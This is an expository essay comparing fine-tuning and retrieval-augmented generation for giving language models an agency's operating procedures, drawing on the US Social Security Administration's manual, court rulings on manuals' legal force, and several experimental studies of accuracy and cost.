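# Fine-tuning or retrieval for teaching language models an agency's operating procedures

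## An agency's procedures and two ways of giving them to a model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, after which it can answer questions on many subjects without consulting a document. What it can state this way is called its parametric knowledge, after its parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A government agency that wants a model to follow its procedures cannot rely on parametric knowledge alone, because the training data may have included an outdated copy of the agency's manual, scattered pages of it, or none of it.

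The agency can supply what is missing by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on the manual and so changing its weights. Or it can leave the model as it is and use retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, in which software looks up the relevant passages for each question and places them in the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. Businesses face the same choice with product handbooks and contracts, but at an agency a clerk acts on the answer, a claimant may lose money by it, and on appeal somebody will ask which rule the clerk applied and whether the rule was lawful.

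### Where a manual ranks

Operating procedures are the written steps staff follow to handle a case, such as what evidence to ask for, how long to wait for it, and when to deny a claim. They rank low among legal sources. Statutes, which the legislature passes, rank highest, followed by regulations, which the agency makes under powers that statutes grant. Together, these fix the agency's mandate, meaning what the law requires or permits it to do. Guidance ranks below both and tells staff or the public how the agency applies the law. A manual is the body of guidance that contains the operating procedures. Decisions in individual cases rank last because, with exceptions, they settle only one person's claim.

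The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits, sorts its rules in nearly this way. Its *Current Program Rules* lists the law, the regulations, the Commissioner's rulings and then the operating instructions for employees. Those instructions include the Program Operations Manual System (POMS), which staff use to process claims.

According to SSA's *Help Using The POMS*, POMS has more than 20,000 pages, divided into parts, chapters, subchapters and sections. The table of contents, SSA's *Program Operations Manual System (POMS)*, lists twelve parts, including General, Disability Insurance, Supplemental Security Income, and one for the wording of notices and letters. A section's number shows where it belongs, so GN 03106.075 is section 075 of subchapter 06 of chapter 031 in the General part. Anyone can read nearly all of the manual, since the public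 version, according to SSA's *POMS Home*, omits only internal data-entry instructions and sensitive content. SSA publishes amendments with a background note and a summary of changes, and it issues Emergency Messages for urgent changes. The rule in force on a given day may therefore be spread across two documents, a section and the message that changes it.

Staff must follow these procedures. SSA (2013), a ruling on drug addiction and alcoholism, requires adjudicators at every level of review to apply POMS and the agency's other instructions. A manual carries much less weight in court. The leading case is *Schweiker v. Hansen*, reprinted in SSA's *SSR 81-29c* (1981). In June 1974 a woman asked an SSA field representative whether she could get mother's insurance benefits. He wrongly told her she could not, and he did not recommend a written application, as the agency's Claims Manual instructed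 him to do. She applied after learning of the mistake in 1975, received twelve months of back payments, and sued for the twelve months before the 1974 interview. The US Supreme Court ruled against her because a valid regulation required a written application, and it held that the Claims Manual "has no legal force, and it does not bind the SSA". The Court also said the representative may have made the error because he did not know of a recent amendment.

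*Manual Override*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, describes a later split among federal appeals courts over whether HALLEX, SSA's manual for hearings and appeals, is enforceable. The Ninth and Third Circuits treat it as unenforceable, while the Fifth will send a case back if a breach of the manual prejudiced the claimant. For veterans' benefits, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rule 105. Criteria governing disposition of appeals* (2019) binds the Board of Veterans' Appeals to statutes, regulations and the General Counsel's precedent opinions, but not to departmental manuals. The Board can therefore reach a different result from a claims clerk who followed the manual exactly.

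SSA's published rulings have less force than a statute or regulation but bind every part of the agency. SSA's *Applicability of Decision to Other Cases* (2003), POMS section GN 03106.075, forbids staff to apply a court judgment for one claimant to anyone else. If SSA adopts the court's ruling more widely, it issues revised instructions. The exception is a Supreme Court interpretation of the Social Security Act, which staff must treat as precedent in all similar cases. Anyone who assembles documents for a model has to preserve these distinctions, or the model will receive genuine text that a clerk must not use.

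### A missed interview

An agency's manual, its bulletins and the statute can conflict. In an invented example, clause 12.4 of a benefits manual tells staff to wait 10 days after a claimant misses an interview before denying the claim. On 1 July the agency issues a bulletin that changes the wait to 14 days, but the statute requires 15 days' notice.

A clerk who asks on 3 July how long to wait could get the answer 10, 14 or 15, each supported by a document. The procedure set the wait at 10 until the end of June. The wait is now 14 because a later version of the procedure replaced the earlier one, which is called supersession. The mandate requires 15, so neither version complies with it.

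Fine-tuning on the manual changes the model's weights so that it is more likely to answer "10" to a question about missed interviews. The bulletin has no effect until someone retrains the model. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged and puts clause 12.4, the bulletin or both into the prompt, depending on what the search finds. The model then answers from that text.

### What it means to add knowledge

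Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval*, give a formal statement that covers both methods. They start from a set $Q$ of $N$ multiple-choice questions, each with $L$ options and one correct answer $c_n$. The knowledge score of a model $M$ is its accuracy on the set:

$$\mathrm{acc}(M,Q)=\frac{\#\{q_n : M(q_n)=c_n\}}{N}$$

On their definition the model has some knowledge of the subject if its score exceeds $1/L$, the score that guessing would earn on average. Now suppose there is a body of text $B_Q$ that bears on the questions. Knowledge injection is the search for a transformation $F$ that takes the model and the text and returns something better:

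$$M' = F(M, B_Q) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{acc}(M',Q) > \mathrm{acc}(M,Q)$$

Fine-tuning produces $M'$ by changing the network's weights, while retrieval produces it by attaching a search system to the original network. The statement lets us compare the two methods on the same scale, and it makes clear that the text must contain the answers.

It is also a weak measure, because the $1/L$ threshold doesn't account for luck. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gets 25 right on average with a standard deviation of about 4, so a score of 28 passes but is very weak evidence that the model knows the material. Ovadia and colleagues concede that a model that reasons well can make educated guesses on material it does not know. An agency would also have trouble keeping the answer key correct. The right option for clause 12.4 changes on 1 July, and after that date it depends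 on whether the question is about the manual or the statute. Finally, a model that chose "14" by luck gets the same score as one that took it from the bulletin.

Ovadia and colleagues also take from earlier work a list of reasons why a model gets facts wrong, and the list fits the clerk's question well. The subject may be missing from the model's training data, or the information there may be out of date. The model may have seen the fact in training but not retained it, which happens most with rare facts, or later training may have overwritten it. The model may also have retained the fact but fail to reason with it. Almost any of these could explain an error about a clause in a public manual like POMS, since web text makes up much of a model's training data and probably includes some of the manual. If it does, further training partly refreshes what the model has already seen, as Ovadia and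 colleagues point out.

### Fine-tuning step by step

Software first cuts the manual into tokens, pieces of text about the length of a word or shorter. The model takes the tokens up to some point and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows. The measure of error, or loss, for a stretch of text is

$$\ell(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

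where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Say that, on reaching the number in clause 12.4, the model gives "10" a probability of 2 per cent. That token adds $-\ln 0.02$, or about 3.9, to the loss. The training program works out how a slight change in each weight would alter the loss, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla\ell(\theta)$. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If repeated passes raise the probability of "10" to 60 per cent, the token's share of the loss falls to about 0.5.

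The loss sums over tokens with equal weight. In a thirty-token clause, the number of days is only one token, so the model can reduce the loss a good deal by getting better at official prose in general, even if it still can't reliably predict the number.

Engineers apply this procedure to different kinds of text. In continued pretraining, also called unsupervised fine-tuning, they feed the model the raw manual, as its developer fed it raw text at the start. Ovadia and colleagues use this form and note that it usually needs a much lower learning rate than the original training. A higher rate risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses knowledge it had before.

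Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of inputs and desired outputs. One pair might be the question "How long do I wait after a missed interview?" and the answer "10 days, under clause 12.4". The loss is the same, though trainers commonly count it only over the answer. A person or another model has to write the pairs. If a model writes them, its errors pass into the model being trained, as Guruprakash and Krithika (2026) warn in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*. The best-known use of supervised fine-tuning is instruction tuning, which turns a raw text-predictor into a model that responds to requests. Ovadia and colleagues argue that instruction tuning does not necessarily teach new facts and so is not enough on its own for knowledge injection. Their argument is fair for general-purpose instruction data but weaker for question-and-answer pairs drawn from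 the manual itself, because those pairs contain the facts. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred outputs. Ovadia and colleagues hold that this, too, improves the quality of responses more than the breadth of knowledge.

Adjusting every weight of a large model is expensive. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the common economy. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with

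$$W' = W + BA$$

and training changes only $B$ and $A$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension, or rank, of 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. Guruprakash and Krithika put the usual saving at two to three orders of magnitude, with a small loss of quality on the tasks for which people tune models. How many new facts such small matrices can hold is a separate matter. LoRA does have one administrative convenience: the agency can store the added matrices as a separate file and remove them, which restores the original model exactly.

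Whichever form the agency chooses, fine-tuning produces a large set of slightly different weights. The change that made "10" more probable is spread across many of them, and the same weights also affect the model's output on other clauses and subjects. An official therefore can't open an entry for clause 12.4 to read it, check its date or delete it.

### Retrieval step by step

Before anyone asks a question, retrieval software cuts the manual into chunks, passages short enough to index and to fit several at a time into a prompt. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of tokens, regardless of where that falls in the text. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents*, describe a commercial Chinese system, built by their company, that searches about 73,000 official documents. It cuts each document by article, so that no chunk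 contains parts of two provisions with different effective dates.

An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The model is trained to give passages with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. A database stores the vectors. The same model turns each question into a vector, and the software looks for the stored vectors nearest to it, usually by dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. For example, with vectors of only two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) and clause 12.4 at (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 0.96. A section on overpayments at (0, 1) scores 0.6 and ranks lower. The software keeps the $K$ chunks with the highest scores.

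Search by vectors is called dense retrieval. Sparse retrieval, with BM25 as its standard formula, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. It tends to do better than dense retrieval when a clerk types an exact section number. Many systems run both and merge the lists. Some then rerank the results with a slower model that scores each candidate passage together with the question. This allows a finer comparison than the dot product, because dense retrieval computes each passage's vector before the question is asked.

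Similarity in meaning is not enough to determine whether a passage is in force, because the old clause and the new bulletin may differ by only one number and have nearly identical vectors. Wang and colleagues therefore record each document's dates, issuing body and scope when it enters the system. Before ranking passages, the system excludes those that do not apply to the case. If the remaining passages cannot settle the question, the system abstains, meaning that it declines to answer and states what information is missing.

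The software then builds the prompt by putting the retrieved passages $b_q$ before the question $q$. Ovadia and colleagues write this prompt as $\tilde q = b_q \,\|\, q$ and the model's output as $M(\tilde q)$. A working system also adds instructions, for example to answer only from the passages and to give the section number. The model generates its answer one token at a time. Its weights are unchanged, so its parametric knowledge can still influence the answer.

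Guruprakash and Krithika call retrieval the default pattern for organisations whose questions concern documents that the model's vendor did not train on. They add that it moves the reliability problem to the search, because a model given the wrong passage will faithfully quote it. SSA already uses retrieval. MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief*, a report of a June 2026 talk by Brian Peltier, the agency's chief AI officer, describes a chatbot that searches a vector database of SSA policy documents and links each answer to the underlying text. Peltier said that frontline employees use it daily, and that some had previously turned to Google to find the agency's own policy. His account is evidence that staff wanted such a tool, but it includes no figures on how often the answers are right.

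Two variants change the search step. One skips it and puts the whole manual into the prompt. For a short manual this is simple and omits no passage, but POMS is far longer. At roughly 500 tokens a page, its 20,000 pages come to 10 million tokens, ten times the window that Google reported for Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. Long prompts also require much more computation, since in a standard model the work of relating every token to every other grows with the square of the length. Including a single chapter is more realistic. In the other variant, the model runs its own searches, reading the results of each query before deciding whether to search again. On clause 12.4, it might next look for later bulletins and then for the statute behind the clause, if its instructions or training lead it to.

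### Retrieve, train, or divide the work

The simplest advice to an agency is to use retrieval, which puts the rule in the prompt, where an official can inspect it. The early comparison by Ovadia and colleagues also favoured retrieval over continued pretraining, though it used small models and general-knowledge questions.

Others would fine-tune the model on the manual. A procedure usually draws on definitions, exceptions and a customary order of steps that lie hundreds of pages apart, and an experienced caseworker knows to look for an exception before a search would suggest it. Training might give a model a similar grasp of the whole manual and remove the need for a long prompt with every question.

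A middle position is for the agency to train the model to handle a case but leave the number of days to retrieval. Handling a case includes asking for the interview date when it is missing and applying a clause together with its exceptions.

The choice between the two methods depends on questions of fact, most of which can be illustrated with the missed interview. How much of a manual does training store in the weights, and can the model use it when a clerk words the question in an unexpected way? Does training on unfamiliar clauses make a model more prone to hallucination, that is, to confident statements that are false or that no available source supports? How often does a search return clause 12.4 but miss the bulletin? When the answer is "14 days", can the clerk trace it to a text that an appeal body would accept? What does the agency have to do on 1 July, and how can it tell that the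 old number is gone? Which method, if either, would reveal that 14 days is still one day short of the period in the statute?

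## The case for retrieval and the head-to-head comparisons

An answer about procedure is correct if it matches a document in force. The agency could have set the wait after a missed interview at either 10 days or 14, so a model can't work out the number by reasoning, as it might work out the answer to a chemistry question. It has to get the number from clause 12.4 or the bulletin that changed it.

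Supporters of retrieval start from the premise that if the text of a procedure makes an answer correct, the agency should give the model that text. Software can copy a clause into the prompt word for word, so "10 days" stays "10 days" and "must" does not become "should", whereas training keeps no such copy. The argument also depends on the empirical claim that a model uses a fact more reliably when the fact is in its prompt than when it must rely on its weights.

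Some supporters of retrieval also cite upkeep and cost. The Government Digital Service, which runs the UK government's website, concludes in *GOV.UK Chat* that retrieval gives more accurate and relevant answers than fine-tuning because the site's content changes so often. Those frequent changes would still be a reason to prefer retrieval even if a freshly trained model answered just as well. In *A New Chapter in Smart Governance*, Chen and Yu compared a base model, a fine-tuned model and a retrieval system on legal enquiries at the University of Hong Kong. The fine-tuned model came closest to the wording of the reference answers, but it made more false statements than the base model and cost five times as much as retrieval. The article gives no accuracy figures, so it is hard to tell how much the systems differed in accuracy.

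Controlled experiments give the empirical claim some support. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) compared large pretrained models given the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, using questions that required the models to apply it. Overall, the models generalised more flexibly from the prompt. Reversals are a known difficulty for fine-tuning. For example, a model trained on "Form 88 is the notice of denial" may fail when asked for the number of the denial notice. However, the experiments also showed that fine-tuned models could manage reversals if the fact belonged to a larger structure of related knowledge. A manual full of cross-references might be such a structure.

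The gap also depends on whether the model reasons before answering. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before they answered. The models then made better use of facts from fine-tuning, especially on questions that needed several steps. On strict reversals, where the training text contained no intermediate steps to reason through, models with the documents in the prompt still did best. In these experiments the researchers put the right text in the prompt, whereas an agency's software has to find it.

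### New facts and continued pretraining

Ovadia and colleagues tested the full retrieval system, including search, on facts that the models were very unlikely to have seen. They collected Wikipedia articles about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the training cutoff of the three 7-billion-parameter models they tested: Mistral, Llama 2 and Orca 2, an instruction-tuned relative of Llama 2. GPT-4 wrote four multiple-choice questions about each chunk of text, each with four options, and picked the two most specific. After a manual check, 910 questions remained.

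For fine-tuning, the researchers used continued pretraining, with up to five passes over the text. They also tried a version with ten GPT-4 paraphrases of every chunk. For retrieval, they put up to five chunks before the question. In every condition, they counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer.

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.481 | 0.353 | 0.456 |
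| Retrieval | 0.875 | 0.585 | 0.876 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.504 | 0.219 | 0.511 |
| Fine-tuned with paraphrases | 0.588 | 0.392 | 0.566 |
| Fine-tuned, plus retrieval | 0.810 | 0.326 | 0.820 |
| Fine-tuned with paraphrases, plus retrieval | 0.830 | 0.520 | 0.826 |

Retrieval raised Mistral's accuracy by 39 percentage points, compared with 2 for plain fine-tuning and 11 for fine-tuning with paraphrases. Llama 2 scored worse than chance after plain fine-tuning. Even with the relevant passages in its prompt, the fine-tuned Llama 2 scored 0.326, below the original model without any passages, which suggests that training had damaged its ability to use text in its prompt. Each model scored best with retrieval and its original weights. An agency that fine-tunes a small model on its manual in this way, then adds retrieval as a safeguard, could end up with a worse system than retrieval alone would have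 given it.

The test suited retrieval unusually well. Every question came from a chunk in the index, and the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each one specific enough to answer without further context. Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge that this one-to-one match between questions and chunks helped retrieval. In contrast, a clerk's question about a missed interview may require the clause, the bulletin and the statute, and may share few words with any of them. The researchers also used only Wikipedia text, and continued pretraining was the only kind of fine-tuning they tested. Their models are now three years old and very small by current standards.

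Retrieval's lead was smaller on material that was probably in the models' original training data. Ovadia and colleagues also used five subjects from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, and tested each model with and without worked examples in the prompt. Retrieval beat fine-tuning in 28 of the 30 comparisons. Both exceptions involved Llama 2, and in one of them the difference was a single chemistry question out of 100. On anatomy questions without worked examples, Mistral scored 0.556 with neither method, 0.570 after fine-tuning and 0.681 with retrieval.

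That last figure depended on the number of passages. Mistral scored 0.615 with one passage, 0.681 with two and 0.630 with three, and no number worked best across the models and subjects tested. In anatomy, astronomy, biology and chemistry, the retrieval scores in the main comparison are the best of the five settings tried. They slightly overstate what an agency could expect from retrieval, because it would have to choose its setting before it knew which questions would come in.

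*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used multi-hop questions, which are closer to a clerk's work because they require the model to combine several facts. There were more than 10,000 questions, again drawn from Wikipedia, about events of 2024. Mistral scored 0.276 unmodified, 0.320 after continued pretraining and 0.654 with retrieval. The order is the same as in 2023, although retrieval scored lower than it did then.

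The continued-pretraining score is probably too low to represent the method fairly. Yang and colleagues trained with LoRA on a portion of each model's attention layers and did not add paraphrases. They also describe cutting the articles into chunks of 1,000 tokens, with an overlap of 200, and then truncating every training sequence to 300 tokens. Each chunk starts 800 tokens after the one before, so if they truncated the sequences as described, they trained the models on only 300 of every 800 tokens and left out more than 60 per cent of the text.

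### Where training scored higher

Yang and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers, which outperformed retrieval. Fine-tuned Mistral scored 0.813, 16 points more than with retrieval. The advantage was also 16 points for Llama 2, and 13 points for an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2. These scores could reflect practice at the test as well as knowledge of the events, so they don't establish that an agency could write questions and answers about its manual, train on them, and do without retrieval.

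The researchers cut the event descriptions into 200-token chunks and had DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 each write two questions about every chunk. They trained on DeepSeek's questions and tested on GPT-4's, so the test asked different questions about the same events, and presumably often about the same facts. Some of the gain may therefore come from knowledge the model stored in its weights during training, which is what an agency would want.

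The supervised models also learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. Yang and colleagues gave them a classification head, an extra layer that chooses among the options, and trained it on questions of this kind. In the other conditions, they used the letter that the model rated the most probable next token as its answer. The models in the retrieval condition had only three worked examples in the prompt to learn from. Machine-written questions can also contain cues, such as a correct option that is more detailed than the rest, and a trained classifier can exploit these without any information about the event.

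Results on older facts suggest that fine-tuning helped through test practice. The researchers applied the same methods to QASC, a set of eight-option science questions whose content the models had probably seen in part during their original training. Supervised fine-tuning raised Mistral's physics score from 0.354 to 0.806, a gain of 45 points, compared with 54 on the 2024 events. If the method worked mainly by teaching new facts, it should have helped much less with science. The two versions of Llama 2 offer a further hint. Instruction tuning gave the model no knowledge of 2024, yet with retrieval the instruction-tuned version scored 0.753 and the plain one 0.672.

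Training a model on questions about one set of events and testing it on another could separate the explanations. If accuracy stayed near 0.8, the model would have learned the format or the cues, but if it fell back towards 0.3, the original score would have been mostly knowledge. Yang and colleagues did not run this test or try retrieval with the supervised models. They acknowledge that supervised fine-tuning can blur the difference between acquiring knowledge and learning the patterns of a task. The 0.813 score is weak evidence that the facts were in the weights, and it would be unwise to expect similar accuracy from a model that has to answer a clerk in its own words, with no options to choose from.

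Training also helped more than retrieval in a medical comparison. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared Gemma 3, a general model with 4 billion parameters, with MedGemma, a version of the same size that its developers adapted to medicine. On 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Gemma scored 46.4 per cent and MedGemma 53.3 per cent without retrieval. Adding retrieval raised Gemma's score to 47.3 per cent and lowered MedGemma's to 51.4 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant.

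The search returned at least one passage in 96 per cent of calls, and almost three on average. But to avoid leaking answers, Buskila used explanations written for questions in a different exam, so a passage could be on the right topic and still not settle the question. Many of the questions also ask for a diagnosis or the next step in treatment, which the candidate has to infer from a patient's findings. Buskila adds that a model this small may struggle to read three passages and solve the problem at once, and that MedGemma may already have learned much of what the passages contained.

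None of this measures how well training stores the clauses of a manual. Medical facts recur across a huge literature in many wordings, while a clause may appear only once. Retrieval also had no access to the source of the exam questions, whereas an agency can index the rule that decides a case. Buskila notes that results may differ where the answer appears verbatim in the collection.

The comparison is more relevant to questions that a manual leaves to judgment. For example, a claimant might miss the interview because a bus broke down, when the manual excuses absence for "good cause" without mentioning transport. Retrieving three passages on related subjects may not help a small model decide, but training on many decided cases could, if the agency has such cases and they reflect current law.

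### Tests on agency documents

Melton, Sorokine and Peterson (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generative Models for Document Queries in Transportation Safety*, tested language models on the kind of text an agency works with. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, they gathered about 40 documents on the transport of hazardous materials, including federal regulations and guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency. An expert helped them write 100 questions that a route planner might ask. The three researchers rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had produced them. Llama 2 with retrieval averaged 4.03, Google's Vertex AI 3.41 and ChatGPT 3.03.

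The scores Melton and colleagues report compare three products with different models and different ways of supplying the documents, and have no bearing on fine-tuning. Their abstract calls the systems fine-tuned, which makes the result look like a win for retrieval over training, but their methods section describes no training of weights for any of them. They used ChatGPT's customisation feature and a Google product called Search and Conversation, which refers to a customer's uploaded documents in its answers. The Google system, at least, appears to have used retrieval too.

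Melton and colleagues' results bear on how far to trust retrieval with regulations. The researchers asked whether Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the Department of Transportation's rules, has special provisions for shipping radioactive materials by road. The Llama system answered that it has none, then two sentences later named Title 49 as a place to find the regulations on radioactive transport. ChatGPT and Vertex AI did better on that question, but Melton and colleagues would not recommend any of the systems for full use in the field.

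Newer models still need the documents. *Grounding Large Language Models (LLMs) in Agency Standards* (Samsami and Sayed, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 70 questions about construction inspection. The researchers chose these small and mid-priced commercial models because an agency could afford to use them widely. The questions came from seven documents by the Connecticut Department of Transportation and two federal agencies. Each model answered with no document (closed-book), with five retrieved passages, and with the full document in the prompt.

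Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers out of 5, with half the weight on accuracy. A licensed engineer independently rated 75 of the answers, and the engineer's scores were within a point of the model's 83 per cent of the time. The three models averaged between 2.64 and 2.74 with no document, between 3.95 and 4.17 with retrieval, and between 4.22 and 4.45 with the full document. Without a document, 56 to 64 per cent of answers were factually unacceptable. Retrieval cut this to 7 per cent for Claude, 10 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 19 per cent for Gemini.

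One question was about the diameter of a safety cable on a particular bridge project. Without a document, Claude answered five-eighths of an inch, GPT-4o mini gave a range, and Gemini replied that no single standard existed. When given passages from the drawings, all three correctly answered three-eighths of an inch.

Retrieval helped the models more when the document had not circulated widely. On those bridge drawings, it raised the average score from 1.70 to 4.07. On a digest of federal safety rules, which was probably in the models' training data, it raised the score only from 3.49 to 4.04. An agency with a well-known public manual might therefore see a smaller benefit on average, though it would still need retrieval for recent amendments and internal instructions.

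The document most like an operating manual, a 247-page set of procedures for testing and accepting construction materials, had the lowest score of the seven with retrieval. Its score rose only from 1.83 to 3.25. Samsami and Sayed suggest that its length and dense cross-references made the right passages hard to find. Their software searched only the document that contained the answer, which is easier than the search an agency would need. Of the 70 questions, 66 had answers stated directly in the text, so the average scores may overstate performance on questions that combine several provisions.

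Samsami and Sayed did not fine-tune any model. They cite a 2024 comparison on construction safety by Lee and colleagues, which found retrieval more practical. The experiments by Ovadia, Yang and Buskila did include trained models, but only ones with 4 to 7 billion parameters. Those experiments don't show whether a large current model, carefully trained on a manual, would trail retrieval by nearly as much as Mistral did in 2023.

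### Systems built on retrieval

California's Fair Political Practices Commission, which administers the state's campaign finance and conflict-of-interest rules, receives many questions by email from officials, other agencies and the public. Its staff search manuals to answer them. In a master's thesis at California Polytechnic State University, *Building a Novel Question-Answering system using Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Dua (2025) designed a prototype that drafts replies.

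The software first converts a manual from PDF to Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings, so that it can split the text into sections and keep each rule with the heading that shows what it covers. When an email arrives, the software finds the relevant sections and sends them to ChatGPT, which drafts a reply from them. An employee can check the draft against the sections before sending it. The prototype covers only one manual, although Dua designed it to take in the others.

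Dua planned to check the retrieved sections and answers by hand and to run a survey on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. The participants would compare the system's answers with those of ChatGPT given the manual directly. This comparison is useful because an agency could attach a manual to a chatbot without building anything. The survey's results were still pending when the university announced the thesis defence in September 2025. Participants from the general public can judge whether an answer is clear, but few could tell whether it states California's disclosure rules correctly.

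The UK's system is much larger and is already in use. Government Digital Service (2026) launched GOV.UK Chat in the government's mobile app in May, to answer questions using 80,000 pages of guidance. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions in two earlier public pilots. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service* puts the system's accuracy at 76 per cent in an early benchmark and 90 per cent later. If the 90 per cent rate applied to all 26,000 questions, about 2,600 would have received an inaccurate answer, and many of the users would have had no caseworker with them to notice the error.

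### Putting the whole manual in the prompt

POMS is too long to fit in a prompt, but some manuals are much shorter. A 2,000-page manual with 500 words a page would have a million words, or about 1.3 million tokens at roughly 1.3 tokens per English word. Real documents give similar figures. The 247-page Connecticut manual produced prompts of about 175,000 tokens, or 709 a page, which would make 2,000 pages about 1.4 million tokens. The hazardous-materials collection that Melton and colleagues assembled has 1,026,515 words, almost the same as the hypothetical manual.

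Such a manual still would not fit in a window of one million tokens. Even with a larger window, the agency would pay to process the whole manual for every question. At an assumed price of $1 per million input tokens, that costs $1.30 per question, while processing five passages of 500 tokens costs a quarter of a cent. If staff ask 10,000 questions a day, the manual costs $13,000 a day and the passages cost $25. Vendors can lower the cost of using the full manual by storing the processed text and reusing it, but an amendment near the beginning usually requires them to reprocess everything after it.

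For documents that fit in the context window, providing the full text brings a small improvement. Samsami and Sayed found that full documents scored 0.11 to 0.17 points higher than retrieval on their five-point scale, and the difference was statistically significant for only one of the three models. Full documents took about 31,000 tokens of context per question, compared with 900 for retrieval. Some of the improvement came from cases where the search had missed the right passage. For example, Gemini could not identify the engineer on one drawing with retrieval because the name was not in the five passages it received, but it found the name when the prompt included all the drawings. The Connecticut manual was too long to include in full, so the comparison leaves out the document on which retrieval did worst.

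Long prompts are useful even to an agency that still uses search, because the search can return whole chapters. A 50-page chapter is roughly 33,000 tokens, about what the models in that experiment handled, and it would include many of the definitions and exceptions that surround clause 12.4. The software then needs to find only the right chapter, which is easier than finding the right paragraph. But the bulletin of 1 July is a separate document, and if nobody adds it to the prompt, a model given all 2,000 pages of the manual will still answer "10 days".

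## The case for training the manual into the model

A model that has learned the manual doesn't need a copy of it in the prompt. Such a model would be useful to companies that run customer-service agents, because their agents receive the company's rules with every request. Researchers use the term "policy internalization" for training a model to follow a policy document that isn't in its prompt.

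*Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that company policies take up 1,000 to 50,000 tokens of the prompt, while a typical question takes 50 to 200. The rules cost 20 to 250 times as much to process as the question. At the price assumed earlier, $1 per million tokens, an agency with 10,000 questions a day would pay $500 a day for a 50,000-token prompt. Retrieving five passages per question would cost only $25 a day, so the saving is a good reason to avoid long prompts but a weak reason to choose training over retrieval.

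A better reason for training is that procedures interact. Suppose clause 12.4 sets the wait at 10 days, chapter 1 defines "days" as working days, chapter 9 treats a posted letter as received five days after posting, and chapter 20 suspends all deadlines while a claimant is in hospital. None of the last three mentions interviews, so a search for "missed interview" will probably find clause 12.4 and miss the others. In *Generation-Augmented Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticise retrieval from specialist scientific documents on similar grounds, because cutting a document into chunks separates evidence that belongs together and taking the few best matches doesn't guarantee complete coverage. Supporters of training hope a model could learn to take the hospital rule into account unprompted, as an experienced caseworker would.

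A model can also misapply a rule in its prompt. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Claude Sonnet 4 agent working from a short airline policy. A silver member flying economy asked to add a second checked bag. The policy gave her two free bags, but the agent charged her for one of them. Training the agent to apply the baggage rule might have helped more than giving it the rule again.

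Finally, a trained model can work without an index, so the agency has no vector database to maintain. A small enough model could run on a laptop in a field office with no connection. All of these advantages depend on the model learning the manual.

### Trained questions and altered questions

Part of the evidence that models learn facts poorly from fine-tuning comes from *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), a Stanford study of the fine-tuning services that OpenAI and Google were selling in late 2024. The researchers trained five models on pairs of questions and short answers. Some pairs contained new facts, taken from news reports of September 2024 or from profiles of invented people. Others changed something the models already knew, such as a medical guideline or the name of a function in a programming library. The researchers then asked the models the training questions again, along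 with versions that reworded the question or applied the fact to a case.

OpenAI's three models recalled the new facts almost perfectly when asked the training questions again. On altered questions, the five models averaged 37 per cent for new knowledge and 19 per cent for updated knowledge. Without the two Gemini models, which answered at most 6 per cent of even the training questions about new facts correctly, the averages are about 60 and 25 per cent. GPT-4o mini did best, with 98 per cent on reworded news questions and 89 per cent on reworded questions about the invented people. The larger GPT-4o scored only 56 and 19 per cent.

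The models did much worse when they had to use a fact. For example, after learning that someone weighs 189 pounds, a model might be asked whether that person weighs more than 150. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on such yes-or-no questions rose from 38 to 45 per cent, still below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. On questions that compared two people, its accuracy fell from 37 to 30 per cent.

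One of the medical examples resembles a caseworker's problem. A guideline had raised the age for routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, from 60 to 75 for adults with no other conditions. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave the new age when asked. But when asked about a healthy 72-year-old woman, it recommended the vaccine and cited the old threshold. A model trained on clause 12.4 could recite "10 days" and then give a claimant the wrong deadline.

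These results weaken the argument about interacting chapters. A model has to use two trained facts at once to combine the 10-day wait with the definition of "days", and the models in this experiment could not do that reliably even with two people's body weights.

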